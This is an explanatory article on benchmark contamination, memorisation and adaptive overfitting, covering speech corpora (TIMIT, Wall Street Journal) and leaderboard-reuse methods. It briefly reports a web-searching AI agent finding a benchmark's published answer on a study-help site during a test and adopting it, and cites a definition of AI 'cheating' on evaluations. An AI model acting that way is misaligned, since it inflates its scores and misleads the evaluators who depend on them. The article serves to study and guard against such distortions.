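# Memorised benchmark answers in machine-learning and security evaluations

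## What a test score shows, and how known answers distort it

A benchmark is a collection of problems with known correct answers, which researchers use to score and compare computer systems. An *item* is one problem together with its answer, such as a recording and its transcript, an exam question and its key, or a program and the bug in it. Most benchmarks are fixed corpora, published once and reused unchanged, so laboratories can compare results across years. But publication also puts the answers in circulation, and a system may reproduce them without having the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Researchers have encountered this problem with speech recognisers, bug-finding tools, hacking challenges and language models.

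### Why test items stay apart from training

A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples. If a program for reading handwritten digits only stored every example image with its label, it would score 100% on those images and fail on new ones. Its score on the examples would not distinguish it from a program that had learned the general shape of each digit. Researchers therefore test systems on cases withheld from training. *Generalization*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, explains that nobody can compute the error on all possible cases, because nobody knows the distribution they come from. Researchers can only estimate it from a random selection of withheld cases.

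Developers usually split the items into three sets. The system learns from the *training set*. Its builders use the *development set*, often called the validation set, to compare versions and choose settings. They keep the *test set* out of both steps and use it only to estimate performance on unseen cases. TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions from trivia websites, has 78,785 training questions, 8,837 development questions and 11,313 test questions in the version that Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) analysed in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*.

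The development set is needed because whoever picks the best of many versions by score will partly pick the one that happens to suit the items used for scoring. This applies even without training, as when an evaluator rewrites the instructions to a finished language model until it does well. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies, suggests tuning on 70–80% of the items and reporting results only from the remaining 20–30%, with two to five further items for experiments by hand. It lists tuning and reporting on the same items among the most common and consequential mistakes.

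If a system gets 650 of 1,000 test items right, its accuracy on those items is 65%. People usually want to know how likely it is to correctly answer another item from the same source that it has not yet been given. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, released by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, calls these quantities "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy" respectively, and warns that evaluators often report a single figure without making clear which they mean.

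Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out three conditions under which one can stand in for the other:

- The test items are independent of the system, which among other things rules out training on them.
- The items are independent draws from one and the same distribution.
- There are enough of them.

The last condition can be quantified. For items marked right or wrong, the standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of items. At 65% accuracy, a test of 100 items has a 95% margin of about ±9 percentage points. MMLU has 14,042 multiple-choice questions, so its margin at the same accuracy is about ±0.8 points. Technology executives now quote MMLU results to shareholders, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*.

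Adding items to a test does not make it independent of the answers a system has already been exposed to. If the system has been exposed to a fifth of the answers, its score is too high by the same amount on 100 items as on 14,000, and the larger test only estimates that inflated score more precisely.

### What validity means

Most people care about the mathematical ability a test is meant to measure rather than its particular questions, but nobody can measure that ability directly the way they can measure height. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses this comparison, taken from social science, to explain the term "construct". An evaluation is valid to the degree that its scores are evidence for the claim people base on them. Bean, Kearns and colleagues define construct validity in nearly those terms in *Measuring what Matters* (2025). They reviewed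 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the articles introducing them offered any evidence of construct validity.

Some psychologists treat validity as a property of the test. Freiesleben and Zezulka follow others who treat it as a property of the conclusion someone draws from the score, which is as good as the assumptions behind it. This second view suits the present problem better, because the same score can support one claim and not another. A score of 65% shows that the system answered 65% of these questions correctly, whatever it had seen before, but it shows that the system would do about as well on new questions of the same kind only if the independence condition holds. That condition is a matter of *internal validity*. Whether the result carries over from test conditions to ordinary use is a matter of *external validity*, which a test can lack even when no answers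 were memorised. Known answers undermine internal validity, so they also distort any wider claim that rests on the score.

### How a system comes to have the answers

*Generalisation* means performing correctly on new items of the same kind as the test items. The digit reader generalises when it recognises a seven written by someone whose handwriting it was not trained on.

*Memorisation* means answering an item correctly because the system has seen that item or its answer before. Lewis and colleagues found the test question "where are the cones in the eye located" in a benchmark whose training set has "where are cone cells located in the eye". A system can answer "retina" just by matching the two questions. One way to try to distinguish memorisation from skill is to reword the items. The idea, as described in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*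 (2026), is that a model that memorised an item does better on the original wording than on a paraphrase, while a model with the skill does equally well on both. This test is imperfect because a memorised answer can still work after the question is reworded, as the cone cells example shows.

*Contamination* is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It can happen unintentionally, as when a program gathering text to train a language model copies a web page where someone has posted an exam with its answer key. The term describes the data rather than the model's behaviour, and a model can train on a page and retain nothing from it. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) separates exposure to the question alone from exposure to the question with its answer. Some researchers cited in the survey use the term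 "contamination" only when the overlap improves performance.

*Adaptive overfitting* is a gain specific to one test set that comes from choosing or adjusting systems by their scores on it. It can occur even when no test item is in the training data. Suppose a team enters a contest, submits twenty versions and keeps the one that scores highest on the public leaderboard. The team never sees an answer, but each score gives it a little information about the answers. Google, in a post on such contests, explains that the model and test data stop being independent once a team changes its model because of a score it has seen. Böhme, in *Adversarial Benchmarking*, a 2026 keynote to software-testing researchers, describes the symptom as performance that rises on benchmark B but stays level or falls on B′, a hidden benchmark built by the same method.

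*Search-time leakage* happens when a system finds the published answer during the test itself, for instance on the web. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, recorded a case with Tongyi Deep Research, a language-model agent that searches the web before it answers. Partway through a medical question, the agent opened a page on the study-help site Chegg that gave the answer, then dropped its own line of reasoning and adopted what it had found. Wang and colleagues grade a leak as milder when the agent finds only the benchmark's name or the article on which the question was based. NIST points out that an agent can look up answers to items that appeared after its training ended, so using a recent model or a recent test does not prevent this kind of leakage.

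### How much memorised items add to a score

A simple formula shows how memorised and unseen items combine:

observed accuracy = f × p_m + (1 − f) × p_g

Here f is the share of test items that the model has memorised, p_m is its accuracy on those items, and p_g is its accuracy on items it has not seen. Suppose a model has memorised a fifth of the test (f = 0.2) and correctly answers 95% of those items (p_m = 0.95) and 60% of the rest (p_g = 0.60). Its score is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.19 + 0.48 = 0.67. A competitor that has seen none of the items and scores 65% ranks below it, although the competitor would score five points higher on new items.

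Memorisation raises the score above p_g by f × (p_m − p_g), here seven points. With these accuracies, the weaker model overtakes the stronger one once f exceeds 0.05/0.35, about 14% of the test. Such a reversal depends on unequal exposure. If every model had memorised the same share of items equally well, all the scores would rise and the gaps between them would shrink to 1 − f times their size, but the order would stay the same. Reversals may well be uncommon in practice, which is the claim in the title of *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*.

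Lewis and colleagues supply real numbers for the formula. They manually checked a sample of test questions from a version of Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine, and found that 32.5% had a duplicate or paraphrase in the training set. They then scored several systems separately on each kind of question.

| System | All test questions | Question repeated from training | Only the answer repeated | Neither repeated |
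|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder (consults Wikipedia) | 51.4% | 71.3% | 48.3% | 34.5% |
| BART (answers without consulting documents) | 26.5% | 67.6% | 10.2% | 0.8% |
| Lookup of the most similar training question | 26.7% | 69.4% | 7.0% | 0.0% |

Fusion-in-Decoder was the strongest system of the group. Putting f = 0.325 and p_m = 0.713 into the formula gives it an accuracy of about 42% on questions without a duplicate, compared with 51.4% overall. The program in the bottom row only finds the nearest training question and repeats its answer, so it cannot produce an answer that isn't in its training data. It still scores slightly higher than BART, a neural network the researchers trained for the task.

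The formula oversimplifies by treating every item as either memorised or unseen. A model may remember the opening of a solution but not the rest, or may have seen a closely related problem. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports experiments on small models that had trained on the test problems of MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Their recall was brittle and varied with the length of the solution and with the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each next word is. The evaluator's settings can therefore change p_m even when the model stays the same. The largest of these models had 344 million parameters, far fewer than commercial models have, and the exact pattern may differ in bigger ones.

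More seriously, calling the seven points "inflation" assumes that, without memory, the model would have got 60% of the memorised fifth right, as it did on the other questions. But widely copied questions may also be easy ones. If the model would have solved 90% of them unaided, its score without memory would be 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 66%. Memory would then have added only one point, and the model would still have ranked above the 65% competitor without it. If the memorised questions were hard and the model would have solved only 30% of them, its score without memory would be 54%, and memory would have added thirteen points. The observed results are the same in all three cases.

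This problem affects a common measurement, the "estimated performance gain". *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) uses it to mean the score on the whole benchmark minus the score on the part that looks clean. In the example, the estimate is seven points whatever the true gain. The table above has the same weakness, since Lewis and colleagues expected frequent answers, such as countries and public figures, to be scarcer among the questions with no overlap, which would make those questions harder for reasons other than memory. Overlap also doesn't guarantee a gain. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), estimates that 52% of Natural Questions was contaminated, with virtually no effect on the score. Either the models had retained little from the overlapping text or they could answer those questions without it. Comparing the same model before and after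 it is trained on the items is cleaner, but only someone able to train the model can do this. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking* (2025) makes this comparison and also tracks the items that the model already answered correctly.

### When recall is the skill under test

A test of factual knowledge measures what a model has retained, so it is fine for the model to know that cone cells are in the retina because it read a biology textbook. Remembering the answer is not enough on a test of reasoning. Bean and colleagues note that for many abilities, how a model reaches an answer matters as much as the answer itself. They offer "repeating memorised answers is not reasoning" as an example of how a benchmark's makers might define the limits of the term. Many benchmarks test both recall and reasoning. When Wang and colleagues wanted medical questions that required reasoning, they removed the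 shortest half of two collections, on the grounds that short questions more often need only a remembered fact.

Memorised answers can distort a test score even when the test is of factual knowledge. Suppose a quiz of 1,000 questions is used to estimate how many of a million facts a model knows. A model that learned 60% of the million from encyclopaedias will score about 60%, and the score is informative because the encyclopaedias covered the facts in the quiz as well as they covered the rest. If the same model is also trained on the answer key, it may score 100% without knowing any more of the other 999,000 facts. The score is then no longer a good estimate, because the model learned the sampled facts separately from the rest. The same applies to agents that search the web. A medical research assistant should be able to find good articles, but an exam's answer key won't help it with a patient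 whose case isn't on the exam.

Whether known answers distort a score therefore depends largely on what the evaluator set out to measure. Hamin and Edelman, writing for NIST in 2025, say a system cheats in an evaluation when it exploits a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how someone implemented it, "solving the task in a way that subverts the validity of the measurement." No such gap exists when the listed items are the whole job. A company whose help desk answers the same 200 questions every day can put those questions into the system, test it on them, and take the score at face value.

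## TIMIT and the Wall Street Journal corpus: fixed speech data reused for decades

TIMIT, a speech recognition corpus of short sentences read aloud, first appeared on CD-ROM in 1988 and is one of the oldest benchmarks in machine learning. The Wall Street Journal corpus, mostly recordings of people reading from the newspaper, followed in the early 1990s. Their designers took care to keep test material out of training but could not control how laboratories used the discs. Researchers were still reporting scores on the Wall Street Journal corpus's 1992 test sentences nearly thirty years later.

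### Why DARPA paid for common recordings

In the mid-1980s many funders were wary of artificial intelligence because researchers had often promised more than they delivered. Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, proposed stricter evaluation to address this concern. According to the textbook chapter *Datasets*, by Moritz Hardt and his co-authors, Wayne enlisted NIST to create shared speech data and graded his programme by how well recognisers did on it. The chapter quotes the computational linguist Kenneth Church, who called the project "glamour-and-deceit-proof" and thought it kept its funding because sponsors could measure progress over time.

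Testing had often been careless before that. In early pattern recognition, according to a 1973 textbook that Hardt and his co-authors quote, researchers often had very few samples and used the same ones to design a system and to test it. Even a careful laboratory that recorded its own test speech would have produced a figure that outsiders could hardly interpret. The usual measure is the word error rate:

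word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of words the recogniser replaced with other words, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words in the correct transcript. One wrong word in an eleven-word sentence gives a rate of 9%.

A recogniser's error rate depends heavily on who is speaking and what they say. Pallett's *DARPA February 1992 Pilot Corpus CSR "Dry Run" Benchmark Test Results* lists the lowest error rates that any system reached in a trial of the newspaper material, ranging from 6.7% to 55.8%. The 6.7% is for three people reading sentences with a limited vocabulary, after the systems had trained on some 2,400 sentences from each. The 55.8% is for unfamiliar speakers dictating in their own words. A laboratory that chose its own recordings could therefore make a weak recogniser look strong.

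### How TIMIT separates training from test

TIMIT takes its name from Texas Instruments, which made the recordings, and MIT, which transcribed them. Garofolo, Lamel and colleagues (1993), in *DARPA TIMIT Acoustic-Phonetic Continuous Speech Corpus CD-ROM*, describe about five hours of speech from 630 people, most of them employees of Texas Instruments. Each person read ten sentences of three types.

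| Type | Different sentences | Speakers per sentence | Sentences per speaker | Recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA: chosen to bring out dialect | 2 | 630 | 2 | 1,260 |
| SX: written to cover pairs of speech sounds | 450 | 7 | 5 | 3,150 |
| SI: taken from existing texts and plays | 1,890 | 1 | 3 | 1,890 |

Every TIMIT speaker read the same two SA sentences, so both texts appear in training and test no matter how an evaluator divides the speakers. One is "She had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year", which separates Americans who say "greasy" with an s from those who say it with a z.

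The suggested split has 462 training speakers and 168 test speakers. If the SA sentences were left in, 336 of the 1,680 test recordings would repeat a text from training, so f would be 0.2 in the formula for memorised items. A recogniser trained on 462 recordings of the sentence containing "greasy wash water" could supply that phrase after identifying only the first few words. Garofolo and colleagues therefore tell users to leave the SA sentences out of the test. They also advise against training on them, because they make up a fifth of the training recordings and would give a few words too much weight.

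TIMIT's smallest recommended test set, the *core test set*, has 24 speakers, two men and one woman from each of eight dialect regions. Each speaker reads five SX and three SI sentences, and no two speakers read the same sentence, so the set contains 192 recordings, each of a different text.

No speaker appears in both training and test, so a recogniser cannot benefit from having learned a test speaker's voice. The February 1992 trial gives a rough idea of how much such familiarity can reduce errors. On sentences from a 5,000-word vocabulary, the lowest error rate was 16.6% for unfamiliar speakers, 12.9% for speakers who had each supplied 600 training sentences, and 6.7% for those who had supplied about 2,400. The groups did not consist of the same people, and the systems were unfinished, so familiarity may not account for the whole difference.

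A separate rule prevents the same sentence from appearing in both the training and test sets. This was harder to arrange because seven people read each SX sentence, so putting one speaker in the test set means removing from training the six others who read the same sentences. The 24 core speakers therefore require the removal of 144 others, and together these 168 people form the *complete test set* of 1,344 recordings. The SI sentences require no further removals because only one person reads each.

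The other rules are about coverage. They reserve 20–30% of the corpus for testing, require both sexes and every dialect region to appear in both the training and test sets, and require the test set to contain every phoneme, or distinct speech sound. These rules do little against memorisation, though they do prevent a recogniser from scoring well by handling only one familiar accent. Some words appear in both sets, but 1,263 of the 2,371 different words in the complete test set do not occur in the training sentences, so a program that only matched whole words it had stored would fail on those.

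TIMIT's 1988 prototype disc divided the material into training and test sets differently from the later disc, and Garofolo and colleagues warn users to train only on what the later disc marks for training. A laboratory that kept using the old training recordings could have included some of the new test speakers without noticing.

The suggested split also lacks a development set, so each laboratory has to make its own. If a laboratory took one from the 144 additional test speakers, five of every eight recordings in it would share their text with a core test item. None of these speakers belongs to the core set, but they read the same SX sentences as the core speakers.

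### The newspaper corpus and the tests of 1992

By the early 1990s, speech recognisers had outgrown Resource Management, the corpus of database queries that DARPA's contractors had used for five years. Doddington writes in *CSR Corpus Development* that a committee of those contractors chose the Wall Street Journal partly because about 50 million words of its text were already machine-readable. The text could also serve as the transcript when people read it aloud, which cost far less than transcribing spontaneous speech by hand.

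In *The Design for the Wall Street Journal-based CSR Corpus*, Paul and Baker describe how the designers divided the text before anyone recorded it, reserving 90% for training, 5% for development and 5% for evaluation. For the tests on unfamiliar speakers, the designers planned a different group of readers for each part. They removed duplicate sentences from the test material because the newspaper repeats stock captions, which would have counted too heavily. They also divided the evaluation paragraphs into four groups to provide four independent test sets. They wanted to test on the newest text, since a recogniser in real use has to cope with articles written after its training, but they had already committed the 21 most recent files to training.

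For the trial, NIST sent two CD-ROMs of evaluation recordings to four laboratories on 17 January 1992. The laboratories returned their systems' transcripts by 17 February, and NIST reported the scores two days later. The laboratories had received the training data so late that they had no time to overfit, and one described its own tests as "little more than pilot tests for debugging purposes".

The official test followed in November. NIST's *November 1992 ARPA Continuous Speech Recognition Benchmark Tests Corpora and Instructions* (1994) lists about 330 recordings from eight unfamiliar speakers for each of the main reading conditions. The conditions differed in vocabulary size and in whether the readers spoke punctuation aloud, as in dictation.

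NIST also supplied language models, which estimate how likely one word is to follow another. Some of these had a *closed vocabulary* of 5,000 words, which the recogniser has in advance and which includes every word in the matching test, whereas the newspaper's 5,000 most frequent words cover only 91.7% of its running text. Participants therefore have some information about the answers, since the recogniser can rule out every word that is not on the list. Laboratories can still be compared fairly because they all get the same list, but a system's error rate is lower than it would be on an ordinary page of the newspaper.

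### After the discs became public

In June 1994 NIST released the November 1992 test to the public on three discs. The instructions open with a boxed warning to read the test rules first and not to "examine the included transcriptions" unless those rules allow it. The transcripts were on the same discs as the test recordings, although NIST had put the texts for the training recordings on a separate disc. The package also contained NIST's scoring program, so users could check their results without sending them to anyone.

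In 1992 the participants ran their systems on sentences that were new to them, and NIST did the official scoring. But a laboratory with the same discs in 1995 could run the scoring program after every change to its recogniser, keep the version with the fewest errors and publish that result. The gain would be adaptive overfitting, and a reader of the paper could not distinguish the result from a score computed only once.

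A small test makes such gains easier to achieve. *Rethinking Evaluation in ASR* (Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reports that the November 1992 sentences average 17 words, so the 330 sentences contain roughly 5,600 words. The best published result it cites is an error rate of 2.8%, or about 160 mistakes. An improvement of a tenth of a percentage point means five or six fewer mistakes. Anyone who tries several dozen versions of a recogniser could easily find one that does that much better by luck.

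The answers were also in print before the recordings were made, since the test sentences come from articles the Wall Street Journal published between 1987 and 1989. Each prompt on the discs has a code identifying the original article and paragraph. Paul and Baker kept the test articles out of the official language-model training text, but a laboratory that used another copy of the newspaper's archive might have trained on them by accident.

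Frequent testing was also one of the programme's benefits. Church recalls that researchers who had at first objected to official tests twice a year began to evaluate themselves every hour. Testing that often is ordinary engineering on a development set, but it can lead to adaptive overfitting on the public test set. *Large-Scale Automated Vulnerability Addition and the Search for Truth* (2016) later proposed generating new test material on demand to keep feedback fast for bug-finding tools.

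### Known items or unfamiliar speech?

A recogniser that does well on an old test and badly on new speech may have overfitted to the old items, or the new speech may be of a different kind. To tell these explanations apart, we need three error rates: E_old on the old test, E_fresh on new items recorded in the same way, and E_new on the other kind of speech.

E_new − E_old = (E_fresh − E_old) + (E_new − E_fresh)

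The difference E_fresh − E_old measures overfitting to known items if the fresh items are no harder. The difference E_new − E_fresh measures the effect of a mismatch in speaking style, vocabulary or recording conditions. Researchers have made such fresh test sets for image recognition, but no comparable result is widely known for TIMIT or the November 1992 sentences. Hardt and his co-authors recount TIMIT's history without alleging that laboratories overfitted to it. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt argues that public test sets served the field much better than statistical theory gave reason to expect, but his evidence there comes from images.

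Studies that train on one speech corpus and test on another give only E_old and E_new. Likhomanenko and colleagues trained the same 270-million-parameter neural network on five corpora separately, then on all five together. The word error rates below were measured without a language model.

| Training data | Wall Street Journal, Nov. 1992 | TED talks | Common Voice (volunteers reading Wikipedia) | LibriSpeech (audiobooks, clean) |
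|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal, 82 hours | 11.7% | 42.1% | 78.0% | 32.7% |
| TED talks, 452 hours | 9.9% | 7.9% | 36.7% | 12.4% |
| Common Voice, 693 hours | 9.7% | 47.0% | 15.4% | 36.3% |
| LibriSpeech, 960 hours | 7.9% | 13.0% | 29.9% | 2.7% |
| Telephone calls, 2,300 hours | 9.5% | 12.4% | 50.7% | 14.4% |
| All five | 2.0% | 5.7% | 13.2% | 2.5% |

The network trained on the newspaper corpus goes from 11.7% on its own test to 78.0% on Common Voice. The first column of results suggests that the cause is too little training data rather than overfitting. The four networks trained on a single other corpus all did better on the newspaper test than the network trained for it, and they can't have done so by remembering its recordings, because they had not trained on any of them. The newspaper test is clean, carefully read speech, which is easy for a recogniser with enough training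 of almost any kind, but the newspaper network had only 82 hours. Likhomanenko and colleagues also suspect that the amount of data is part of the reason for that network's poor results elsewhere.

Their results also allow a small check on tuning. They tuned the newspaper network on a development set from 1993, where its error rate was 13.5%, 1.8 points higher than on the 1992 test. The four networks they tuned on other corpora also did worse on the 1993 sentences, by 1.4 to 3.1 points. If tuning had fitted the newspaper network to the 1993 sentences, its gap should be smaller than the others, but it falls within their range. This check covers only one laboratory's tuning of one model, so it cannot rule out an effect from decades of choices by the whole field.

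The February 1992 trial had already shown that mismatch alone can produce very large gaps, since no laboratory had had time to tune its system to the test sentences. The best error rate for unfamiliar speakers was 17.1% when they read sentences from the 5,000-word vocabulary and 55.8% when they dictated freely. When speakers read their dictated sentences back from a text, the error rate for the same words fell to 50.2%, so spontaneous delivery accounted for only a few points of the gap. In a different condition, one laboratory's error rate rose from 16.6% to 26.0% when it switched from the headset microphone to a second one.

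Commercial systems show a similar contrast. In *WER we are and WER we think we are*, Szymański, Żelasko and colleagues (2020) tested three of them on 50 recorded call-centre conversations and measured error rates of 16.5% to 19.2%. They cite published rates of 3% to 7% for the newspaper corpus but did not test the three systems on it, so the two ranges come from different recognisers as well as different speech.

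Szymański and colleagues ran the commercial systems on Switchboard, a public test of telephone conversations, and found error rates of 10.2% to 11.6%, compared with a best published result of about 5%. Both results come from the same test items, so a difference in recordings cannot explain the gap. Szymański and colleagues point out that research systems usually get audio already cut into segments and use a language model built from the benchmark's own training text, while the commercial systems had neither advantage. Overfitting by the research systems would also widen the gap, and the study cannot separate it from these other causes.

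Some speech is difficult to recognise even when the training data match it. Picheny, Tüske and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging the Boundaries of Speech Recognition*, trained recognisers on interviews with Holocaust survivors, many of whom speak accented English and are at times overcome by emotion. Their best system had an error rate of 21.7% on other interviews from the same archive. A simpler version, again trained on matching data, had error rates of 25.9% on the interviews and 13.5% on broadcast news. A recogniser can therefore do much worse on such interviews than on newspaper sentences without having memorised anything.

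Likhomanenko and colleagues also found that, among public tests, TED talks best predicted performance on a private collection of social-media videos, while the November 1992 newspaper test was among the worst predictors. They compared only six models and call for a larger study. The newspaper test would be a poor guide to performance on videos even if no laboratory had tuned on it, because the speech is so different.

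### Why researchers kept using the old tests

Picheny and colleagues say the newspaper corpus and its successors have lasted for practical reasons. The data cost little or nothing, come with few restrictions, and have documented training and test sets with baseline results that others can easily reproduce. New data can be expensive. In the early 1990s, DARPA had a more realistic corpus, in which people asked for airline information in their own words, but Doddington says it cost too much to collect in the growing amounts needed to train recognisers.

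Fixed tests also make results comparable. Hardt and his co-authors argue that if every laboratory gathered its own test set by the same written procedure, the sets would still differ enough to make comparison hopeless. Hardt adds in his essay that when different model designs share the same training data, their rankings carry over from one dataset to another much better than their scores do. When the design stays the same and the training data change, as in the table above, the rankings can shift considerably. The network trained on Common Voice comes fourth of six on the newspaper test and last on TED talks.

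Speech recognition improved greatly on these corpora. Doddington credits work on TIMIT and Resource Management with the first serious advances towards recognisers that work for any speaker. On newspaper sentences read by unfamiliar speakers, the best error rate in February 1992 was 17.1% with a 5,000-word vocabulary and 37.9% with 20,000 words. By 2018, the best error rate on the November 1992 test was 2.8%. The two tests use different sentences, and repeated tuning may have contributed to the later figure. But tuning can't explain most of the fall, because Likhomanenko and colleagues trained a network on LibriSpeech, without any newspaper recordings, and it reached 2.9% on the same test once they added language models built from the same kind of text as the test.

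## Choosing systems by their scores on the same test set

Probability theory limits how much a laboratory can gain from adaptive overfitting on any fixed test. The limit is tight if the laboratory chose all the versions of its system before seeing any scores, but very loose if earlier scores shaped later versions. When researchers collected new test items for several heavily used benchmarks, they found far less adaptive overfitting than the loose limit allows.

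### Systems fixed in advance

Suppose an organiser draws n test items at random from a large population of similar items, and a team has built its system without knowing which items came up. Its score on these items estimates its true accuracy, the share of the whole population it would get right. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance that the two differ by more than ε:

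P(|score − true accuracy| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2ε²n)

Now suppose the team has k systems. The chance that at least one score is off by more than ε cannot exceed the sum of the k separate chances, a rule called the union bound. That sum is at most 2k·e^(−2ε²n). Setting it equal to δ, the risk of error the team will accept, gives the margin:

2ε²n = ln(2k/δ), so ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n))

With 1,000 items and δ = 0.05, the margin is 4.3 percentage points for one system and 8.0 points for 10,000 systems. The margin grows slowly because k appears inside a logarithm. If the team picks the best of the 10,000 systems, that system's score will still be within 8 points of its true accuracy with 95% probability.

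### Why the bound fails once scores guide the next system

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a system that does not depend on the test items. A team that builds its second system after seeing the first one's score breaks this condition, because different test items could have produced a different score and led the team to build a different system. The union bound then has to cover every system the team might have built after any sequence of scores.

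That number grows very quickly. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) point out in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that a score on n items can take n + 1 values, so a team following a fixed rule could arrive at up to (n + 1)^(k − 1) different systems by round k. With 1,000 items, three rounds allow about a million possible systems, and the margin is 9.4 points, wider than for 10,000 systems fixed in advance. By round 400 the formula gives a margin of more than 100 points, which is too wide to guarantee anything. Up to logarithmic factors in n, the margin grows like √(k/n) when the team adapts and like √(log k / n) when it does not.

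*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows that scores can be inaccurate in practice by describing an attack that makes them so. The lack of a useful guarantee doesn't prove this on its own.

### A high score from random guesses

Suppose a leaderboard scores answers to 1,000 yes-or-no items, and the correct answers are coin flips that nobody can predict. A participant can still climb it, in a slightly strengthened version of the attack:

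1. Submit 400 lists of random answers and note each score.
2. Reverse every answer in each list that scored below 50%.
3. For each item, submit the answer that most of the 400 lists now give.

A random list scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. Its typical distance from 50% is about 1.26 points, so after step 2 the average list is right on 51.3% of the items. That is a tiny advantage, but all 400 lists have it on the same items. On any one item, right votes outnumber wrong ones by about 10 on average, with a standard deviation of about 20. The majority is therefore right with probability

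Φ(√(2k / (πn))) = Φ(0.505) ≈ 0.69

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve lying below x standard deviations. The final list scores about 69% on the leaderboard and would score 50% on new items.

The best of the 400 random lists would score only about 55%, so most of the gain comes from combining them. For 401 systems fixed in advance, the bound on the gap between score and true accuracy is 7 points. The gap for the final list, the only submission that used any earlier score, is 19 points. In the original attack, Blum and Hardt discard the lists that score below 50%, which wastes half the submissions and gives about 64% with the same numbers. They tried it on a simulated contest with 12,000 hidden answers, 4,000 of which counted towards the leaderboard. The leaderboard score rose well above chance, while accuracy on the other 8,000 answers stayed near 50%.

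Ordinary-looking analysis can have the same effect as deliberately submitting random lists. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples. Each example had 10,000 attributes, all unrelated to the label. The analyst keeps only attributes whose correlation with the label has the same sign in both sets and is large enough in both, then combines the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scores over 63% on both sets but 50% on fresh data. The test set was not an independent check because the analyst had already used it to choose the attributes. Böhme warns of the same problem when the maintainers of a bug-finding tool try every change on one benchmark.

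### Leaderboards that reveal less

The attack needs informative scores, so one remedy is to report fewer of them. Blum and Hardt's *Ladder* does this separately for each team:

1. Score the new submission privately.
2. If it beats the team's best reported score by more than a set margin η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and report it.
3. Otherwise, report the previous best again.

With a margin of 2 points and a previous best of 70%, a submission scoring 71.5% appears as 70%, and one scoring 72.7% appears as 72%. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so a team can see at most about 1/η improvements however often it submits. This leaves far fewer possible sequences of reports than (n + 1)^(k − 1), so the union bound becomes useful again. With a suitable margin, the error in the best reported score is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), even if the team adapts every submission. Blum and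 Hardt also prove that no method can do better than the order of √(log k / n).

The guarantee covers only the best score so far, so a team learns almost nothing about a submission that falls short. It is also weak at ordinary test sizes. For 1,000 items and 400 submissions, the bound in Blum and Hardt's theorem exceeds 30 points whatever the margin. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, improved the rate from n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4) by adding randomness. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so a participant with ten accounts makes ten times as many items necessary. Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each rank on the leaderboard instead of one for each team, which removes the need to know who owns which account.

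The Ladder did much better in their experiments than the theorem guarantees. They used a version that sets its own margin, at about one standard error of the difference between two submissions. Even when they adapted the attack to this version, the reported score rose no more than expected from picking the best of the same number of random lists. When they reran 1,785 real submissions to a contest on Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own leaderboard. This shows that the Ladder did no harm, but the contest had little overfitting for it to prevent.

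*Thresholdout*, the method of Dwork and colleagues, is meant for an analyst who wants to check many ideas against one hidden test set, which they call a reusable holdout. The analyst proposes a classifier, or any other quantity that can be averaged over examples, and the algorithm answers as follows:

1. It compares the average on the training set with the average on the hidden test set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold T, give or take some random noise, it returns the training average.
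3. If they differ by more, it returns the test average with noise added and deducts one from a budget B.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

An analyst whose classifier does equally well on both sets therefore learns only that the two averages are close. The noise comes from *differential privacy*, a set of techniques for publishing statistics that barely depend on any one person's record. Here it keeps the answers from depending much on any one test item. In theory, the number of questions can grow exponentially with n, provided the number that draw on the budget grows more slowly than n². Some such restriction is hard to avoid. *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, an overview by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, cites proofs that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no practical algorithm can accurately answer many more than n² arbitrary questions when each may depend on earlier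 answers.

When the simulated analyst used Thresholdout with a threshold of 4 points, the reported accuracy stayed within about 4 points of the true accuracy. In a second simulation, 20 of the attributes carried a weak real signal, and the analyst still found a good classifier. But Dwork and colleagues used less noise than their proof requires. For 400 questions, a tolerance of 5 points and 95% confidence, their theorem requires over six million test items, even with a budget of one.

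Modern neural networks also pose a practical problem because they often get nearly every training example right. If a network scores 99% in training and 80% on the test set, the gap exceeds the threshold on almost every question and uses up budget. The theorem allows another estimate to replace the training average, so an organiser could use the score on a separate development set. Someone still has to keep the test set hidden and run the algorithm, which is impossible once the answers are public.

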